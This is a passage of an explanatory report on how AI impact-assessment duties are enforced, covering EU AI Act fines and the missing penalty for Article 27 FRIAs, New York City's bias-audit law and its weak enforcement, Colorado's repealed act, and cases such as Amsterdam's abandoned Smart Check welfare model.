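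The FRIA is not among those formalities. If an authority discovers that the housing office never wrote one, the most obvious power to use is Article 79, which covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose an equality body shows the authority that the model wrongly flags members of the minority group at 2.7 times the rate for everyone else. The authority must then check the model against all the Act's requirements and obligations, which seem to include the office's duty to write a FRIA. If it finds a breach, it must order the vendor or the office to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. At the original error rate, investigators would open checks on about 80 more honest claims in that time. If the response is inadequate, the authority itself provisionally bans, withdraws or recalls the system, and the Commission and other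 member states normally have three months to object.

A missing FRIA can therefore contribute to an order, but only once the authority has another reason to think the model is dangerous. Often the best evidence of danger would have been in the FRIA, so an office that doesn't write one gives the authority less to act on than an office that honestly records the disparity. The stop rule in M-25-21 avoids this problem because a missing assessment is enough to trigger it.

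The equality body may also find it harder to collect evidence than under the Act's original text, which let such bodies request documents directly from companies and deployers. Under the amended Article 77, in the Future of Life Institute copy, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. This spares companies some duplicate requests, but the equality body has to wait for an office that may be short of staff.

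Article 80 covers providers that wrongly exempt their own products from the high-risk class. An authority with good reason to doubt an exemption must examine it and, if the provider was wrong, set a deadline for the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the product to get round the rules. A provider that misread the exemption in good faith can avoid a fine under Article 80 by complying in time, even if its customers have used the product for years without a FRIA.

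### Fines, and the absence of Article 27

Article 99 caps the fine for each breach it lists at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A vendor with 100 staff and a turnover of €40 million could pay up to €1.2 million for selling the housing model without a conformity assessment, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for the same breach.

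| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Provider's duties, such as conformity assessment | €15 million or 3% |
| Deployer's duties under Article 26, such as monitoring | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading a regulator in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |
| No FRIA, ordinary deployer | Whatever national law provides |
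| No FRIA, deployer under the AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| No DPIA (under the GDPR) | €10 million or 2% |

The second and third rows come from Article 99(4), which lists the articles whose breach carries that fine. The list does not include Article 27, which requires the FRIA. The omission may have begun as a drafting accident, since the Parliament added the FRIA during negotiations. But when legislators amended the list in July 2026 to add the information-sharing duties in Article 25, they again left out Article 27.

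The amended Article 99(1) still requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. One country could fine a bank 3% of its turnover for a missing FRIA while another sends a warning letter. Article 99 also lets each country decide how far to fine its own public authorities, which will write a large share of all FRIAs, so the housing office might face no fine at all.

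A dishonest FRIA is also hard to punish. The fine for misleading a regulator applies to information supplied in reply to a request, but deployers submit their FRIA results without being asked. An office that left the disparity out of its template would probably risk this fine only if the authority wrote back with questions.

Under the Omnibus, Article 75c(4) lets the AI Office fine an operator under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", which would cover Article 27. This applies to only a small group of deployers, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the provider's corporate group.

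Suppose a technology group with a turnover of €10 billion builds an exam-marking system on its own language model and uses it in its own private schools. If the schools count as providers of public services and skip the FRIA, the AI Office could fine the group up to €300 million. If the group ignored an order to comply, the Office could add up to about €1.4 million a day (5% of average daily turnover). A rival school that bought the same system and skipped the FRIA would face only the national penalty, though its pupils seem to need just as much protection.

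Before imposing such a fine, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and respect its rights of defence. It can also accept binding commitments instead of continuing the case. A case may start from a complaint or from a national authority's request. The Office must respond to such a request within four months, stating whether it will act. It must publish its decisions, so other deployers would learn what it considers an inadequate assessment.

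For the housing office, data protection law is probably the more serious threat. The GDPR sets its own fine for a missing DPIA, although countries may exempt public bodies from that fine too. A ban on the processing would prevent the office from using the model, regardless of how much it could pay in fines.

### New York City's ban on unaudited hiring tools

There is no record yet of penalties under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the duties begin in December 2027. A comparable rule is already in force in New York City, where *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer or employment agency from screening people with an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city delayed the law twice before its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)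 began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, but the law makes deployment depend on it in the same way, because using a tool whose audit has expired is unlawful. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

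Employers also have considerable control over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A hospital that gave a tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each would need an audit, but one that gave the score 40% and the interview 60% would not.

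*Null Compliance* (2024), from Cornell University, was the first large study of compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked up 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

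| Employers | Number | Audit report found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, some had decided that the law did not cover theirs, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, whereas the students did not apply. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards graduate jobs, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

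Publishing audit results seems to have carried a risk too. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The city can fine an employer that posts nothing up to $1,500 per violation per day. The Cornell team put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination case can cost. Audit firms interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. Its reason is unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

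### The quality of the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find from the law's start until early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, use software to track applicants, but about 2% had published an audit. The law does not cover all such software, so this comparison suggests under-reporting but does not show how much there is.

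The annual deadline did not work reliably. The researchers could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Some successors used data from the same period as the first report, so the employer had updated the document's date without learning anything about the tool's second year. Reports also tended to lack a version number, which made it impossible to know whether both audits examined the same product.

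Audit reports were often weak even when employers followed the rules. If an employer has too little data from actual candidates, the auditor may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did. One audit used random computer-generated scores and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treats real applicants.

Missing information was the commonest defect. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are of unknown ethnicity, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

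- lowest rate = s ÷ (a + x)
- highest rate = (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

A group with 200 known applicants, 90 of them selected, has a selection rate of 45%. If the most successful group's rate is 50%, the first group's impact ratio is 0.9. But if another 100 applicants did not state their ethnicity, the ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers consider the extreme case unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to cast doubt on an audit that appears clean.

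The newer study also found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The Cornell study had found only nine of 386 ratios below that level. The two results are more compatible than they look, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and the newer study counts an audit if even one of them is below 0.8.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to the city's complaint line and repeated one of the agency's reviews. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In one call, the operator suggested complaining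 to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews took their company names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which included only companies that had published something, so employers that ignored the law completely were left out.

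According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that conducts bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main figures.

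Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool was involved and almost never knows how much weight the employer gave its score. The Cornell researchers thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement and that the agency seldom tried it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have started by asking large employers with no published audit why they had none.

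As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, but enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations, names algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

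### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law that went further than New York's, but withdrew it before anyone had to comply. The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and healthcare. Unlike the FRIA requirement, it would have bound most private employers, though many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

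A deployer would have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, benefits and data, analyse the risk of discrimination, report how the deployer measured performance, and explain the safeguards and monitoring. Developers had to supply the information that deployers needed for the assessment. The deployer had to keep the assessment on file, and the attorney general could demand a copy. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A deployer that followed the rules would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which would have given it a reason to complete the assessment even if an inspection was unlikely.

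Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with a statement of his reservations. He worried that it would burden young technology companies and add to a patchwork of state laws, and he objected that it covered discriminatory results even when no one had intended them. He asked legislators to revise the act before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and at a special session in August 2025 they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, a presidential executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

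Supporters of the act argued that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know that software influenced it, and that the company using the software can look for bias far more easily than a rejected tenant can. Businesses replied that documenting ordinary software would cost them a considerable amount, and that terms such as "substantial factor" did not make clear what was covered. Both sides had a point. New York's experience suggests that a vague scope lets careless companies avoid the rules while careful ones pay for lawyers. This is a reason to define the scope better, but it does not show that the assessments would have been useless.

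In May 2026 the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which from January 2027 gives consumers notices and human review of adverse decisions instead of requiring assessments. Human review can correct individual errors in a way that an assessment does not. If a landlord's software confuses an applicant with someone who has a similar name, a reviewer can correct the mistake that week. But review depends on people asking for it, and each person sees only their own case. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 7% of one group and 3% of another. Every rejected applicant could receive a notice and a fair review without anyone comparing the two rates. The 2024 act would have required the deployer to look for that difference once a year.

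Companies that prepared for Colorado's February 2026 deadline, and then for the delayed June one, spent money on a duty that never took effect. Some will remember this as the EU's December 2027 deadline approaches, and may wait to see whether it moves again.

### What European organisations were doing before the deadline

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives some idea of how much work remains. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It also held a few interviews and focus groups with people whose rights such systems could affect.

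None of the providers or deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. A team like the housing office's, with a good DPIA, a 95% accuracy figure and a lawyer's opinion, might easily believe that its assessment is complete.

People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed on whether it was high-risk. FRA suggests they may have known different things about the system or the Act. The provider's answer decides whether anyone has to write an assessment. One of FRA's examples is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call that preparatory work. If the software is wrong and the official does not notice, the applicant could lose the right to asylum. FRA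 wants the Commission to monitor how providers use the exemption, and to consider deleting any condition that they interpret too broadly.

The study is qualitative, so it cannot support a percentage for Europe, and people who agree to such interviews may differ from those who refuse. It also took place when the Act had only just become law, before the duties applied and before the FRIA template and the guidelines on classification existed. "None" is therefore a fair description of the starting point but a weak prediction for 2028. Several respondents expected the Act to help them build better systems and to put competing providers on equal terms.

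### Whether assessments change anything

Critics call impact assessments a box-ticking exercise, in which staff complete a form and then do what they had already planned. Many examples support this view, including the paragraph that a Canadian department pasted into several answers and the random scores in one New York audit. A form can also be missing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 federal AI inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate entries. In New York, City & State (2026) reported on an audit that criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city answered that its latest annual report had documented a record number of these tools.

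A deficient impact assessment can give a court or regulator grounds to act. South Wales Police had written a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for cameras that compared faces in a crowd with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal, in R (Bridges) v South Wales Police, found the DPIA legally deficient because it rested on the mistaken belief that the cameras did not interfere unlawfully with privacy rights. This finding helped the claimant win the case. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force later returned to the technology, after independent testing of the software.

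Sometimes a regulator secures a better assessment while the system stays in use. In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner warned Snap that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot to British users, because it appeared not to have adequately assessed the risks to children and others before launch. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout. It is harder to establish that children were safer afterwards than that the assessment improved.

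Amsterdam offers the clearest case of an assessment that ended a project. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw documented in 2025. The developers adjusted the training data and the gap narrowed. When the city then tried the model on live applications, it showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

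That result took more than completing a form. Amsterdam measured errors by group, tested the model again in real conditions, compared it with the existing process, and had a politician willing to write off the money. An office could complete all six items of Article 27(1) without doing any of that testing. A duty to assess still helps, because somebody has to order the tests, and the duty gives people who want them an argument against colleagues who would rather launch.

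An assessment requirement can also stop a system from being used even if no one carries out an assessment. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. The four uses that the US Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew around its April deadline may be similar cases. Neither example shows that the systems were harmful, and job applicants were worse off if a hiring tool was fairer than the recruiters who replaced it.

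Defenders of assessments also argue that counting the published assessments that led to a refusal may understate their effect, because a team that finds a serious problem early may quietly drop the project, leaving only the surviving projects in the public record. This is plausible but hard to check. The Cornell researchers faced a similar difficulty in New York, where they concluded that nobody could know whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to see. Regulators could make the question easier to answer by also asking each organisation to report every year how many assessments it began and how many of those systems it then changed or abandoned.
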